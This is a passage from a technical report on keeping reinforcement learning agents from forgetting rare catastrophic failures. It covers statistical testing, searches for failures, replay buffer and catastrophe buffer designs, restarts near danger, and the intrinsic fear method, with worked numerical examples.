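Neither result rules out every kind of instability. Expected SARSA still builds its estimates on other estimates, and Schaul and colleagues found about as much churn when they trained a network on actual returns instead. Of the changes they tried in that series of experiments, only replacing the deep network with a linear one cut the churn sharply. The controls in the probe set and the branching experiment remain the best ways to tell general instability from the loss of a particular lesson.

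The rival that looks most like the repeat-failure cycle comes from a popular method of safe training. In constrained reinforcement learning, designers set a limit d on some cost, such as the number of collisions per episode, and the agent maximizes its reward minus λ times the cost. The weight λ (lambda) adjusts itself during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + K(C − d))

C is the cost the agent has just incurred, and K sets the speed of adjustment. Suppose the limit is 25, K is 0.01 and the cost is 45. Each round at that cost adds 0.2 to λ, which makes the agent more careful. When the cost has fallen to 25, λ is at its peak, so the agent keeps getting more careful and the cost drops well below the limit. λ then shrinks, the agent becomes less careful, and the cost rises past 25 again. An observer sees an agent that learns caution, stays safe for a while and then becomes unsafe again.

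Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, saw oscillating or overshooting costs in most of the simulated robot tasks they tried with this method. Engineers who log λ can recognize this oscillation because λ peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does. The lag occurs because λ adds up past excesses and keeps rising until the excess is gone. Engineers can also hold λ constant, which ends this kind of oscillation but would not stop an agent from forgetting. Changing K is another test, since Stooke and colleagues found that a larger K made the swings shorter and smaller. Their remedy, which damped most of the oscillation, lets λ respond to the current excess and to any rise in cost as well as to the accumulated total.

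Those robots touched hazards often, and the limits allowed dozens of contacts per episode. If the limit is zero, the formula can never lower the penalty's weight, λ, so an engineer can rule out this explanation. With a small positive limit and a rare catastrophe, both problems can occur together, because λ falls to zero during a long safe spell just as the old failures are leaving the training data.

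### How many safe episodes are enough

If a fixed policy fails in a fraction p of independent episodes, the chance of seeing no failure in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So after n episodes without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.012, as in the Pong test, takes about 250 episodes without a failure, and ruling out 0.003 takes about 1,000. A single failure in n episodes raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

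A tester needs roughly 1,400 episodes with each policy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between rates of 0.012 and 0.003 at the usual significance level.

Well-trained agents fail so rarely that testing them takes a very large number of trials. The typical humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested fell once in 110,000 episodes, so a tester would need about 330,000 episodes to be 95 per cent sure of seeing a fall. Training the agent had taken fewer than 300,000. To show with the same confidence that a car crashes less than once in 100 million miles, a tester would have to drive it 300 million miles without a crash.

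The episodes also have to be independent. A deterministic policy in a nearly deterministic game can play almost the same episode repeatedly, and 250 near-copies provide little more information than one. Varying the starting conditions helps, as long as they resemble the conditions the agent will face in use.

The bound stops applying once learning resumes, because p in the formula describes one fixed policy. Every update produces a new policy, which the 250 clean episodes did not test. Pooling episodes from a long stretch of training doesn't help, since the result is an average over many policies. If 99 per cent of them never fail and 1 per cent fail in three episodes out of ten, the average failure rate is 0.003. The engineer cannot tell from this average whether the current policy is one of those that fail.

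More recent methods can estimate much smaller probabilities, but like the simpler rule, they apply only to fixed weights, so any further training makes the estimate out of date. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often language models produce specified rare outputs, down to one in a billion. The method alters a copy of the model so that the rare output becomes common, samples from the copy, and then corrects each sample for how much more likely the alteration made it. For the rarest events in the paper's most easily checked tests, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the work of altering the copy. The method needs a precise definition of the event and a training signal that leads towards it.

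### Searching for failures

Nearly all random tests put the agent in situations it handles well. Uesato and colleagues proposed using the failures of earlier versions of the agent to choose better tests. Weak agents fail often, so their training logs contain many examples of failure. The researchers used these to train a network that predicts the chance of failure from the starting condition and the agent's stage of training. To test the finished agent, they drew thousands of random starting conditions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed.

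On a simulated racing track, this search typically needed 5 episodes to find a crash, while random testing needed 1,000. To find a fall by the humanoid, it needed 33 episodes instead of 110,000. That search took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, while random testing would have taken about three days.

Searching for failures doesn't show how common they are, but weighting each failure makes it possible to estimate the rate. If the search picks a track ten times as often as random testing would, each crash on that track counts as a tenth of a crash. With this weighting, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes to reliably estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, while random testing needed 510,000.

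The approach assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to the failures of earlier versions, so it can miss a new kind of failure. The assumption is reasonable for an agent suspected of forgetting, because a forgotten danger is one that some earlier version encountered.

Later work has improved the search. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) also trains a predictor on the agent's log, but then modifies situations step by step to raise the predicted risk instead of choosing from a random batch. This method found 50 per cent more failures. Xu and colleagues replaced the predictor with a model that predicts how the whole episode would unfold. Given 50 simulator runs to find new failures of a parking agent, their best version found 14.5 on average, while random testing found 0.5.

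Xu and colleagues deliberately left out repeats of failures already in the log. With one search method on the camera-driven car, 33 of about 37 failures were exact repeats. Leaving out repeats is right for finding unknown faults, but someone checking for forgetting should keep them and look especially for situations that the agent failed early on, passed for a long time and now fails again.

### Freezing the weights

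If the tests point to forgetting, the simplest remedy is to stop the agent's learning. In the Pong test, the frozen, deterministic agent never attempted the dangerous action. Freezing the agent also makes the statistics usable again, because the policy tested is the one that will be deployed.

An agent's reliability depends heavily on which checkpoint is used. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 checkpoints from across the humanoid's training and found that reliability did not rise steadily, so the last checkpoint was not a safe default. Random testing could not distinguish between 36 of them, which had not failed once by the end of the evaluation. The guided search led to a policy more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have picked. Engineers can use the probe set to narrow the choice in the same way. They then need fresh episodes for the final count, because a checkpoint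 chosen as the best of 50 may owe part of its clean record to luck.

Freezing has to cover everything that affects the agent's choices. A frozen stochastic policy still samples unlikely actions, and at 0.003 attempts per episode it would make about three attempts in 1,000 episodes. Many training programs also rescale the agent's inputs using a running average of past observations. If that average keeps updating after deployment, the policy changes even though its weights stay the same.

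A frozen agent can't adapt to changes. When the brakes wear or the road is resurfaced, a car it controls goes on driving as it did before. Engineers can reduce this problem by training a separate copy in a simulator or on recorded data, and replacing the frozen agent only when the copy has passed the probe set, the failure search and a new run of clean episodes. The copy can still forget old dangers during training, but any resulting crashes happen in a simulator rather than on the road.

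## Keeping past failures in the training data

If an agent has to keep learning, its engineers can keep old failures in its training data instead of freezing its weights, which would stop the learning. They have to decide which experiences the program stores and how often it draws each one for training.

### What the program stores

The agent in the earlier example fails 100 times in its first million steps and then not at all until step 100 million. The table shows what four storage rules would leave in its data at that point.

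| Storage rule | Entries stored | Early failures left | Failures as a share of training draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-in, first-out | 1 million | 0 | 0 |
| Keep everything | 100 million | 100 | 1 in a million |
| Reservoir sampling | 1 million | about 1 | about 1 in a million |
| First-in, first-out plus a catastrophe buffer | slightly over 1 million | 100 | whatever the engineers choose |

Reservoir sampling keeps a random sample of a stream that is too long to store. Suppose the store holds N entries and is already full when the n-th entry arrives. The program picks a random whole number k from 1 to n. If k is no larger than N, the new entry replaces the k-th stored one. Otherwise the program discards the new entry. *Improvements of Dark Experience Replay and Reservoir Sampling* (Kobayashi, 2025) shows that every entry so far then has the same chance, N/n, of being in the store. In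 the example that chance is 1 per cent, so about one of the 100 failures survives, and there is a 37 per cent chance that none does. A reservoir doesn't discard entries for being old, but failures are as rare in it as in the agent's whole history.

A reservoir also accepts a smaller share of new data as training goes on. A new kind of crash that the agent meets at step 100 million has only a 1 per cent chance of entering the store. Kobayashi used a reservoir of 512 entries to train a simulated robot arm to reach for goals. By the end of training, the reservoir accepted only 0.1 per cent of new data. On all six versions of the task, the arm did worse with this reservoir than with any of three modified ones.

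The simplest modification replaces n in the random draw with a number that grows much more slowly, N[1 + ln(n/N)]. After 500,000 arrivals this number is only about 4,000, so the store still accepts about 13 per cent of new entries. That helped the arm, but each arrival at that point has about a one-in-4,000 chance of overwriting any particular entry, so an entry lasts about 4,000 arrivals on average. A failure from the first tenth of training would almost certainly be gone by the end.

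A program can also choose entries by their content. In *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning* (2018), Isele and Cosgun compared four rules for agents that learn several tasks in turn: keep surprising entries, keep rewarding ones, match the overall distribution of experience, or cover as many different states as possible. Matching the overall distribution, which is what a reservoir does, worked most consistently. Coverage did better in one case, much like that of a rare danger, where the tasks that received less training were more important.

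A coverage rule keeps a lone crash because the store holds nothing like it, and deletes many of the thousands of near-identical laps. But a rule that compares only states could keep an example of braking before a bend and delete one of holding speed and crashing, because both start from the same state. Variety may also be useful only for a time. De Bruin and colleagues proposed a buffer in 2015 that holds more varied behaviour, but according to Novati and Koumoutsakos (2019), in *Remember and Forget for Experience Replay*, its designers did not consider it suitable for a policy that is improved many times.

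If the designers already know which outcome they fear, a catastrophe buffer is simpler than any of these rules. Whenever the catastrophe happens, the program copies the steps that led up to it into a separate store, which ordinary experience can't push out. Storing 20 steps for each of 100 failures takes 2,000 entries, or 0.2 per cent of a million-step replay buffer. But the program needs a reliable signal that a catastrophe has happened, and a rule for what to keep when the store is full. Otherwise, an agent that fails thousands of times in one way early on could fill the store with that failure and leave no room for others. Giving each kind of catastrophe its own space prevents this.

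### When a larger buffer makes things worse

Several studies have found that medium-sized replay buffers work best, and that enlarging the buffer, as engineers might do to prevent forgetting, can make an agent worse.

In *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay*, Zhang and Sutton (2017) trained small networks with buffers of different sizes. In a grid world where the agent had to get around walls to a goal, a buffer of 10,000 steps worked well. An agent with a buffer of 100 steps learned nothing, and agents with buffers of 100,000 or a million steps failed to find the best route. In a simulated moon landing, the best size was 1,000 steps, and the two largest buffers failed again. The million-step buffer never filled up in these experiments, so those agents were training on all their past experience.

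One cause is delay. If the buffer holds m entries and the program draws one per step, the chance that it draws a new entry within k steps is

1 − (1 − 1/m)ᵏ

Zhang and Sutton drew ten entries per step, which multiplies the exponent by ten. A new crash then has a 63 per cent chance of being drawn within 1,000 steps if the buffer holds 10,000 entries, but only a 1 per cent chance if it holds a million. An agent with the larger buffer could easily crash again before learning anything from the first crash. To address this delay, they put the newest step into every batch, which sped up learning with large buffers in the grid world but did little in Pong. This guarantees that the agent trains promptly on each new crash at least once, but it doesn't change how long the crash stays in the data.

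The best memory size also depends on other settings, such as batch size. Liu and Zou (2017), in *The Effects of Memory Replay in Reinforcement Learning*, solved the equations of learning for a toy task in which an agent moves along a line. With batches of ten, the agent learned fastest with a memory of about 250 steps. With batches of 40, its results kept improving as the memory grew.

These studies measured how well agents learned, which is only indirect evidence about forgetting. Sanati and colleagues measured forgetting directly in DQNs trained on Cart-Pole for 200,000 steps. They copied the agent, trained the copies for 40 more updates on simulated experience, and checked how far the copies' predictions had moved from the original's. Agents with small buffers forgot a lot, and erratically. Forgetting was lowest, and performance best, at intermediate buffer sizes. Forgetting rose somewhat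 with very large buffers, which the researchers attribute to outdated experience.

The same buffer size may not be best for remembering a danger. This measure covers the agent's predictions in general, and an agent could keep most of them steady while losing its response to a tilted pole. Records of failures also go out of date more slowly than other records. The training target for an ordinary step includes the network's current estimate of future reward, which may be poor in places the agent no longer visits. The target for a crash that ends the run is just the reward the agent received. As long as the environment stays the same, a record of a crash from the first hour of training is as accurate as one from the last. Engineers could therefore combine a medium-sized buffer of recent experience with a small permanent store of failures, and avoid much of the trade-off these studies found.

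### Compressed buffers and broken chains

In *Endpoint Replay*, Panahi, Ashrafi and Du (2026) tried to shrink the usual million-step buffer to a tenth or a fiftieth of its size without losing performance, and found a fault that also matters for catastrophe buffers.

When a program trains on a stored step from state s to state s′, it uses the network's estimate for s′ as part of the target. If the buffer keeps every step, the next one starts from s′, and training on it keeps that estimate accurate. If the program keeps only scattered steps, nothing corrects the estimate for s′. The estimate then shifts as the network trains on other states, and the error passes back to the estimate for s. Panahi and colleagues call targets that rely on such uncorrected estimates "unanchored".

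The researchers tested this on 1,000 steps from a trained agent in Pinball, a game of steering a ball past obstacles. They first trained networks on all the steps. One group then continued with every tenth step, about 100 entries. Another group continued with about 100 entries that each summed up ten steps and started where the previous entry ended. The networks with these linked entries learned the correct values, while the errors of those with scattered entries kept growing. The results were similar for agents that were still playing. When the researchers replaced a buffer of 10,000 steps with one of 1,000 entries, the performance of the agent with linked entries dipped and then recovered, but agents with scattered entries or a reservoir got worse.

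On 12 Atari games, a linked store of 100,000 entries beat the million-step buffer in six, tied it in one and did slightly worse in five. A store of 20,000 entries did slightly worse than the buffer overall. It held 10,000 recent steps and 10,000 summaries of ten steps each, which covered only about 110,000 steps, so an old failure would drop out about nine times sooner than from the million-step buffer.

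A catastrophe buffer should store the entire sequence of steps leading to a failure, without gaps. Every step needs an estimate of the future except the last, because the run ends there.

Summing up ten steps in one entry is riskier for learning about dangers than for learning average scores. If the car made its fatal choice on the fourth step, no entry records that choice, and the crash is attributed to whatever the car did on the first. Panahi and colleagues also train on old entries optimistically, giving more weight to results above the current estimate than to those below it, because old policies made mistakes that the current one would avoid. A setting called τ (tau) controls this weighting. A value of 0.5 gives the ordinary average, and higher values move the estimate towards the best results.

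Suppose that holding speed before a bend is worth 10 in 90% of cases and −50 in the other 10%, while braking is always worth 5. Holding speed averages 4, so the car should brake. But with τ at 0.9, the estimate for holding speed settles at about 9.3, so the car no longer brakes. Panahi and colleagues warn against using the method where outcomes are very random. Engineers who want an agent to remember occasional crashes should train on them with the ordinary rule.

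### Drawing surprising entries more often

Most programs draw stored entries with equal probability. In prioritized replay, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2015, the program prefers entries that the network predicts badly. Liu and Zou give the usual formula, which in this report's notation is

P(i) = |δᵢ|^ω / Σⱼ |δⱼ|^ω

P(i) is the probability of drawing entry i, and δᵢ (delta) is its error, the gap between the fresh estimate and the old one in the learning rule. The exponent ω (omega) sets how strongly the draw favors entries with larger errors. At 0 all entries are equally likely, and at 1 an entry with twice the error is drawn twice as often. Programs usually add a small constant to each error so that no entry has zero probability.

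Drawing some entries more often than others distorts the averages that the network learns, so the program also multiplies each entry's update by an importance weight:

wᵢ = (1 / (N · P(i)))^β

Here N is the number of entries in the buffer, and β (beta) sets how much of the distortion the weights remove. At β = 1 they remove all of it, so an entry that comes up ten times as often as it would under equal sampling counts for a tenth as much each time. Programs commonly raise β towards 1 during training.

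Prioritized replay works well just after a crash. In the car example, the first crash produced an error of −58, so the program would draw it repeatedly until the network had learned from it. After that, the program can draw the crash less often than it would under equal sampling. Suppose a buffer holds a million entries with an average error of 0.1, and the network has learned one crash well enough to reduce its error to 0.01. With ω at 1, the chance of drawing that crash is one in ten million, a tenth of what it would be under equal sampling. With one batch of 32 per step, the program draws it about three times during its million steps in the buffer, instead of 32 times.

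The program also updates an entry's recorded error only when it draws that entry. If the agent starts to forget the crash, the true error may climb to 50 while the record still shows 0.01. The next draw would correct the record and make the agent quickly relearn the danger, but on average that draw is more than 300,000 steps away. Meanwhile, the usual buffer still deletes its oldest entries, whatever their priority. Prioritized replay therefore mostly helps an agent learn from a failure quickly and does little to stop it forgetting later.

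Engineers can reduce the problem by setting a minimum priority for failures. They can also periodically recalculate the error of every entry in the catastrophe buffer. For 2,000 entries, this takes about as much computation as running the network on 63 ordinary batches.

Some methods go further and ignore entries that no longer resemble the agent's behaviour. Novati and Koumoutsakos divide the probability that the current policy would take a stored action by the probability under the policy that took it. If the ratio falls outside the range from 1/c to c, the program skips that entry's usual update. The limit c starts at 5 and shrinks towards 1 during training. In their tests on simulated robots, the method improved total reward with three kinds of algorithm.

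The rule could work badly for old dangers, though. Suppose the car held speed with probability 0.5 when it crashed, and now does so with probability 0.01. The ratio is 0.02, which is below 1/5, so the program skips the crash. The crash starts to count again if the probability rises to 0.1, which is a reasonable safeguard. But once c has shrunk to 1.1, the crash counts only when the probability has risen to about 0.45, and by then the car is nearly as likely to hold speed as when it crashed. The method also pulls the policy gently towards the behaviour recorded in the buffer, including in the entries it otherwise skips, so an old crash could pull the car towards the behaviour that caused it.

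### Reserving a share of every batch

Drawing a fixed number of examples in each batch from the catastrophe buffer avoids the main weakness of prioritized replay, because the agent keeps training on a danger even after it has learned to handle it.

Suppose failures make up one step in 10,000, and the program reserves two places in each batch of 32 for them. Failures are then 6.25 per cent of the training data, 625 times their natural share, and ordinary experience still fills the other 30 places. Panahi and colleagues divided batches in a similar way, with four places for older data of all kinds and 28 for recent data. In the Gran Turismo experiment described earlier, a small reserved share cut the proportion of late policies that left the track by more than half.

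That is a large improvement, but about one policy in nine still left the track. If the store holds only 100 entries and fills two places per batch, the program draws each entry about 20,000 times in a million updates. The network may then simply memorize those 100 situations, which a probe set would reveal.

Engineers who add a reserved share for failures to a prioritized-replay program can easily cancel its effect by accident. With full importance weighting (β = 1), each failure gets a weight of 1/625, because it is sampled 625 times too often. Two failures per batch at that weight count as much as 0.0032 of an ordinary entry, which is what failures would contribute under equal sampling. The agent gets a tiny push away from danger in every batch instead of a full-sized one about every 312 batches, which is steadier but no stronger on average. With β at 0.5, the weight is 1/25, so failures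 still count 25 times as much as they would under equal sampling.

Whether the program needs weights depends on how it chose the entries. Suppose it rehearses every approach to a certain bend more often than usual, whether or not the car crashed. In a table, this would not distort the Q-values, because each one would still settle at the average result of its action. In a network with shared parameters, it would make the estimates near the bend more accurate, perhaps while making others less accurate. Using weights to correct for the extra rehearsal would defeat its purpose. But if the program picks out only the approaches that ended in a crash, it also distorts the agent's estimate of how likely a crash is.

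### How replay can exaggerate a danger

Suppose an action fails 1 per cent of the time, but half of its replayed outcomes are failures. Failures then appear in the training data fifty times too often. If a success is worth 10 and a failure −50, the action's true value is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 50 = 9.4, but its value in the replayed data is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 50 = −20. An agent with an alternative worth 5 should take the action but will learn to avoid it.

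Reserving even a modest share of places for failures can cause a still larger distortion. Suppose the agent takes this action once every 100 steps, the action fails 1 per cent of the time, and nothing else causes failures. Failures then make up one step in 10,000, as in the earlier example. If two of the 32 places are reserved for failures, about 87 per cent of the action's replayed outcomes would be failures.

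This distortion arises when the action's outcome in that state depends partly on chance, as it can on a slippery road or near another driver. If the action always leads to failure there, the agent has no successes to leave out, so there is no distortion.

Exaggerating the odds of failure may be acceptable if the outcome is terrible enough, but the amount of exaggeration depends on how often the agent happens to take the action, so it would vary from one danger to another in ways that the designers didn't choose. They can control caution better by setting the penalty directly and keeping the replayed odds accurate. For accurate odds, the catastrophe buffer should also hold occasions when the agent took the same action in a similar state and no failure followed. If half the stored outcomes are failures but the true rate is 1 per cent, the program can give each failure a weight of 0.01/0.5 =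 0.02 and each success a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. These weights restore the true odds without reducing the situation's total weight in training. The designers need a reasonable estimate of the true failure rate, which they can take from the training log.

### Why replaying catastrophes may not be enough

Lipton and colleagues tried favouring catastrophic states when choosing training examples, and found no improvement over an ordinary DQN. They gave no figures and did not say how strongly they favoured those states, so a small effect is still possible. Their explanation was that the agent needs to know about a danger zone, the states from which a catastrophe is only a few steps away.

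Replaying the final step may not be enough because of how the agent updates its estimates. Suppose a Cart-Pole agent pushes left when the pole is already past saving, and the pole falls. Replaying that step lowers the estimate for pushing left in that state. Pushing right would have failed too, but the agent never tried it, so its estimate may still be 90. The target for the previous step uses the higher of the two estimates, which gives 1 + 0.99 × 90 = 90.1, so the fall has no effect on it. However often the program replays the final step, the estimates for earlier states, where the agent could still have saved the pole, may not fall.

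A danger model, described in the next section, avoids this by penalizing the dangerous state itself, whichever action the agent takes there. The warning still has to come early enough for the agent to recover. When Lipton and colleagues first tried their danger model on Cart-Pole, it failed in some runs because the warning came only in the last five moves, which was too late. They then extended the warning to the last 20 moves.

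If this explanation is right, a catastrophe buffer should work better when it holds all the steps leading up to each failure, along with some near misses in which the agent recovered. The near misses would show the network which action keeps the pole from falling. The Gran Turismo result fits this explanation, since the reserved places went to off-course episodes and not just to the moment of leaving the track. But the two experiments differ in many other ways, including network size and task. A direct test would train two sets of agents with the same reserved share, one replaying only the last step before each failure and the other replaying the last 20. Memorization could also explain the negative result, and this test could rule it out only if both stores held the same number of entries.

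### Restarting near the danger

On-policy agents can't simply replay old crashes. Their updates assume that the current policy produced the data, and a crash from months ago came from a very different policy. If training runs in a simulator, the agent can instead be put back into a situation that once led to failure, where the current policy tries again.

The outcomes after each restart are new, so they occur at their true rate. If the agent now fails 1 per cent of the time from that situation, about 1 per cent of the restarts will end in failure, and the data will not exaggerate the danger. Restarts also make failures much easier to reach. In an earlier example, an agent exploring at random had about a one-in-100-million chance of making five wrong moves in a row. If the program restarts it one wrong move from the danger, the same exploration produces a failure about once every 40 restarts.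 The agent then sees failures it would otherwise almost never see, at no risk outside the simulator.

Ferguson and Law used restarts to try to stop the periodic crashes of their simulated vehicle. The program saved the state at the start of every episode. If the episode ended with a negative reward, the program added that starting state to a catastrophe buffer. Each new episode then began from a state in the buffer with probability p. Ferguson and Law did not report the value of p.

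Restarting made the agent drive more cautiously and noticeably changed its value function, which estimates the future reward from each position. But the agent's average reward per episode did not improve. Ferguson and Law called their version of restarting naive and suggested that a better one might still prevent forgetting.

Average reward is a poor measure of rare failures, and here a more cautious agent could also score lower. The agent received 1 for reaching the target and −1 for a collision. Turning half of a 2 per cent collision rate into successes would raise the average by only 0.02, and stopping short of the target in another 2 per cent of episodes would cancel that gain. Ferguson and Law gave no crash rates for the agents trained with restarts, so a gain in safety could have gone unnoticed.

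The restarts can also lower the average score. Suppose an agent improves from 0.70 to 0.74 on ordinary starts but scores 0.50 on the saved ones. If one episode in five is a restart, the average over all episodes is 0.69, so the improvement looks like a slight decline. Engineers should count collisions separately on ordinary starts and on a set of dangerous starts that the agent never trains on.

It is also doubtful whether rare failures were this agent's main problem. Its best average reward was about 0.7, with 1 for each success and −1 for each collision, so it could have collided in as many as 15 per cent of episodes. An agent that crashes close to that often still has plenty of crashes in its data, so this one may have crashed because the task was hard and not because it had forgotten the danger. If so, the experiment provides little evidence of how well restarts work for an agent that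 has almost stopped failing.

The choice of restart point may have weakened the effect too. The other vehicle moved at random, so an episode that began in the same place could end without coming close to a collision. Saving the state a few seconds before each crash would return the agent to the danger more reliably. As with probe states, the agent must still be able to escape from the saved state. The program must also restore any memory the agent has of recent observations, as Ferguson and Law's network had.

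If p is too low, the agent may forget between restarts, but if it is too high, the agent trains mostly on emergencies and may become worse at ordinary driving. Engineers can start with a small value and raise it if the agent's choices on the probe set start to get worse.

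## Training a separate model to recognize danger

Replayed failures and restarts are both meant to keep the memory of danger in the network that chooses the agent's actions, where it competes with everything else the agent is learning. Lipton and colleagues' method, intrinsic fear, puts that memory in a second network, a danger model trained to estimate how likely a catastrophe is within the next few steps. The agent loses reward whenever it enters a state that the danger model scores as risky. The name echoes intrinsic motivation, a family of methods that add an internal reward to the one from the environment, usually as a bonus for discovering something new. Intrinsic fear adds a penalty instead.

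### How intrinsic fear works

The program needs a catastrophe detector, a rule that recognizes a catastrophe once it has happened, but nobody has to describe the dangerous states in advance. The rule is simple on the hill and in Cart-Pole, because the run ends when the player falls or the pole drops. In Atari games, the researchers counted every lost life as a catastrophe.

When a run ends in a catastrophe, the program puts the last few states on a danger list and all the earlier ones on a safe list. The fear radius sets how many states go on the danger list. With a radius of 20, a Cart-Pole run that fails after 200 steps adds 20 danger states and 180 safe ones. If a run is shorter than the radius, all of its states go on the danger list. Both lists are separate from the replay buffer, so ordinary experience can't displace old danger states.

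After every step the agent takes, the program updates both networks once. For the danger model, it draws half a batch from each list, labels the danger states 1 and the safe states 0, and moves the model's output d(s) towards those labels. For the DQN, it draws an ordinary batch from the replay buffer but subtracts a penalty from the fresh estimate:

y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − λ d(s′)

The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty. (Engineers choose its value, unlike the weight in constrained reinforcement learning, which is also written λ but adjusts automatically.) If the step ended in a catastrophe, there is no future reward to add and the target is r − λ.

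Suppose the player on the hill stands at 0.97, the fear factor is 40 and the discount factor is 0.99. The best Q-value is 90 at both 0.96 and 0.98, and the danger model scores those two positions 0.2 and 0.6. The targets for the two moves are:

Left: 0.97 + 0.99 × 90 − 40 × 0.2 = 82.07

Right: 0.97 + 0.99 × 90 − 40 × 0.6 = 66.07

Going left is better by 16 points. Without the penalty, both targets would be 90.07.

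The player didn't fall in either case. A safe policy can keep producing steps like these, and the program recalculates the penalty each time it samples one. An ordinary penalty for falling affects the Q-values only through recorded falls, which eventually leave the buffer. With intrinsic fear, a policy that drifts up the hill loses reward before it reaches the edge, so the agent can learn from a close approach what it could otherwise learn only from a fall. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a parent scolding a child for running around with a knife.

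The half-and-half batches matter because danger states are rare. If an agent has failed 300 times in three million steps, a radius of 20 gives 6,000 danger states, or one state in 500. About 94 per cent of random batches of 32 would contain none of them.

But this balancing also means that the model's scores are not true probabilities. Suppose that 2 per cent of visits to a certain kind of state come within 20 steps of a catastrophe. That is ten times the overall rate of one in 500, so this kind of state is about ten times as common in the danger half of a batch as in the safe half. The model learns to score it about 0.91. The agent then pays nearly the full penalty for a state that leads to failure once in 50 visits. If p is the overall share of danger states, engineers can recover the true probability with

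q = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)(1 − d))

which turns 0.91 back into about 0.02. Intrinsic fear uses the raw score, so the strength of the penalty depends on how rare failures have been as well as on the fear factor.

The same balancing makes false alarms from the detector harmful. If one alarm in ten is false, about a tenth of the danger list is ordinary states, and the model will score every ordinary state at about 0.1 / (0.1 + 1) ≈ 0.09. With a fear factor of 40, that is a penalty of 3.6 points per step. An agent that earns 0.9 per step on the hill would then lose 2.7 points per step, or 270 in total at a discount factor of 0.99. Falling loses about 40 points once, so the agent would do better to jump. Missed catastrophes do less harm, as long as the detector still catches many of the same kind.

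### Choosing the radius

On the hill, Lipton and colleagues used a radius of 5, because a player can escape with only a few steps' notice. On Cart-Pole, the warning sometimes came too late when the radius was short. In the failed runs, the danger model's score rose above 0.5 for exactly the five moves before each catastrophe. In the more successful runs, the model often gave scores between 0.1 and 0.5, which distinguished mildly dangerous states from highly dangerous ones.

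A penalty teaches the agent something only if one action avoids it. When the pole is past saving, pushing left and pushing right both lead to states with high danger scores, so the penalty lowers both Q-values by about the same amount. The scores therefore have to rise earlier, in states where the correct push can still save the pole. With the longer radius of 20, the researchers also wanted some states to land on the danger list after one run and on the safe list after another, so that the scores would rise gradually.

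In a simulator, engineers can measure the minimum radius before they train anything. They restore the states one, two, three and more steps before recorded failures, and find how far back a capable policy must start to escape. If it usually has to start eight steps back, a radius of 5 will usually cover only states from which the policy can no longer avoid failure.

A radius can also be too wide. Early in training, Cart-Pole runs last fewer than 20 steps, so a radius of 20 puts every state on the danger list. The researchers found that this made training diverge. Penalizing every state can also teach the agent to drop the pole on purpose. Suppose the fear factor is 5 and the danger model scores every state at 1. Each step of balancing then earns 1 − 5 = −4, so at a discount factor of 0.99, balancing forever is worth −400, while dropping the pole at once is worth −4.

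To avoid this, the program phases in the fear factor gradually. At step t it uses

λₜ = λ · min(1, t/T)

where T is the length of the phase-in. Lipton and colleagues set T to 1,000 moves on the hill and a million on Cart-Pole. After 100,000 steps of Cart-Pole, the penalty is therefore at a tenth of its full strength, and by the time it is large, the runs should be long enough to supply safe states. The drawback is that the agent gets the least protection early on, when it fails most often.

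### Results on the hill, Cart-Pole and three Atari games

The experiments date from 2016 to 2018. On the hill, with a fear factor of 40, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs of the game, while ordinary DQNs kept falling at a constant rate.

On Cart-Pole, even with the shorter radius, the successful fear agents survived for millions of steps with a few hundred catastrophes, around 90 per cent fewer than the 4,000 to 5,000 typical of an ordinary DQN. A few hundred failures would still be far too many for a car or a surgical robot. The method is meant to stop an agent repeating its failures, so it needs some failures to start with.

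For the Atari games Seaquest, Asteroids and Freeway, the researchers used a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5. The fear agents earned more reward than ordinary DQNs in all three games. In Seaquest, they died about as often as the ordinary agents. The gains were larger in Asteroids and Freeway.

In Freeway, the danger model probably helped the fear agent mainly by making the game easier to learn, rather than by preventing forgetting. The player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only when it reaches the other side. The ordinary DQN never scored in a few thousand episodes, so it had no skill to forget. The fear agent received feedback about traffic from the danger model long before its first successful crossing.

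The same benefit might explain part of the improvement elsewhere. The hill provides the best evidence that intrinsic fear prevents forgetting. Ordinary DQNs learned a nearly perfect policy there and then lost it, while the fear agents kept theirs. A more direct test would be to repeat the branching experiment described earlier, switching off the danger model's penalty in one of the two copies. The researchers also report that sampling failures more often did not help on these tasks, which suggests that how an agent is reminded of danger matters, but they gave no figures for that comparison.

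### What the theorems guarantee

A penalty for danger can make an agent too cautious, and Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward this can cost. Let η(π) be the average reward per step that policy π earns in the original task, with rewards between 0 and 1. Let π* be the best policy for the original reward and π_F the best policy for the penalized reward. If π* has a probability of at most ε (epsilon) of being in the danger zone, then

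η(π_F) ≥ η(π*) − λε

In words, the reward lost is at most the fear factor times the best policy's probability of being in the danger zone.

The penalty lowers the reward of π* by at most λ, and only in a share ε of its steps, so π* receives at least η(π*) − λε under the penalized reward. By definition, π_F receives at least as much as π* under that reward. Removing the penalty cannot lower what π_F receives, so π_F also receives at least η(π*) − λε under the original reward.

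Suppose the best policy spends 1 per cent of its time in the danger zone. With the Atari fear factor of 0.5, the loss is at most 0.005, which is negligible. With the factor of 40 from the hill, the limit is 0.4, or 40 per cent of the largest possible reward. If the best policy spends more than 2.5 per cent of its time in the zone, a factor of 40 puts the limit above the largest possible reward, so the theorem guarantees nothing. This is a worst case, and the agents on the hill did well with that factor. Still, the theorem is a reason to use a small factor for tasks in which good play takes the agent close to danger, such as crossing a road.

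The result assumes a perfect danger model. A further theorem allows for mistakes by a danger model that has learned from N independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its average error over the states that the policy visits satisfies

average error ≤ 3200 · (V + ln(1/δ)) / N

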